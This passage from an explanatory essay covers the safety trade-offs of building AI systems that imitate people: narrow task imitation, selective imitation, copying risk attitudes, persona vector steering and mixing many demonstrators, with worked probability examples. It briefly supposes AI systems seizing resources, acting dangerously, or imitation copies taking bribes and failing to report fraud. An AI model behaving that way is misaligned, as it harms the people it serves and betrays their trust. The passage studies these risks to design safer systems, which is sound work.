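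Imitating narrow tasks is probably the safest choice. A system that only drafts contracts has few chances to seize anything. But it lacks the wider judgement of a good lawyer, who might notice that the client is laundering money and refuse. Breaking a job into narrow tasks also creates more places for mistakes. If a job needs ten systems in a row and each does its part correctly 98% of the time, the whole job comes out right only 82% of the time, unless a person catches the errors. That person needs much of the judgement the developer had hoped to copy.

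A developer could instead copy some traits and not others. Arbital's *Selective similarity metrics for imitation* describes ways to train an imitator to match a person more closely in some respects than in others. One way is to predict the average and spread of the numbers a person would write down, then draw numbers from a bell curve with that average and spread.

This can go wrong even in a simple case. Suppose a buyer bids either 80 or 120, equally often, so her bids have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. If an imitator matches only the average and standard deviation, and its bids are normally distributed, it will bid more than 120 about 16% of the time, which she never does. According to Arbital, the safety of selective imitation is unclear, because an AI that does a task differently from a human may be doing it dangerously.

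A person's attitude to risk might be easier to separate from her other traits. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish AI agents that act as proxies, which share their users' attitude to risk, from off-the-shelf tools, whose attitude the developer sets or limits.

A developer could copy a founder's estimates of what each decision might gain or lose, then let a more cautious rule make the choice. This would keep her knowledge of the market without her appetite for risk. It wouldn't remove her overconfidence, because it affects the estimates themselves. If the rule approves only projects with at least a 70% chance of success, and she estimates 80% when the true chance is 50%, the project still goes ahead.

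Developers can also suppress a trait by subtracting its persona vector from the model's activations while it runs, but this could weaken related traits they want to keep. If the model represents domineering and firm people in overlapping ways, making it less domineering may also make it give in too easily when it negotiates.

Imitating a mix of people works best when they are good at different things. In one simulated test, Beliaev and colleagues used three demonstrators, each reliable at one of three tasks and almost random at the other two. The best of them scored 0.44 on average across the tasks, while a learner that estimated who was good at what scored 0.70. When all three were good at everything, the learner scored 0.89, slightly below the best demonstrator's 0.94.

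A mixture risks combining people's actions in ways that none of them would. One negotiator might open with a high price and then make large concessions, while another opens low and refuses to make any. A copy that picks one of their styles at random for the opening and again for the response will follow neither strategy in half of its deals, including a quarter in which it opens low and then makes large concessions. A language model is less prone to this because it takes its own earlier actions into account, so after a low opening it should tend to continue like the second negotiator.

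Mixing also spreads a rare fault across every copy. If one of 50 people would always take a bribe and the rest never would, a copy that imitates a random one of them at each decision takes a bribe 2% of the time. Over 50 offers, it has a 64% chance of taking at least one. Making a separate copy of each person would confine the fault to one copy.

The developer could avoid this by having the mixture do whatever most of the 50 would do, so that it never takes a bribe. But this also removes virtues that only a minority have. If only one person in five would report a superior's fraud, the copy would never report it.

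She could set different thresholds for different actions, requiring near-unanimity to move money but only a few votes to raise an alarm. If one vote were enough and each of the 50 had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the copy would raise one in about 39% of innocent cases. Requiring three votes would reduce this to 1.4%. With that threshold, the copy would still report a real fraud more than 99% of the time if each person independently had a one in five chance of reporting it.
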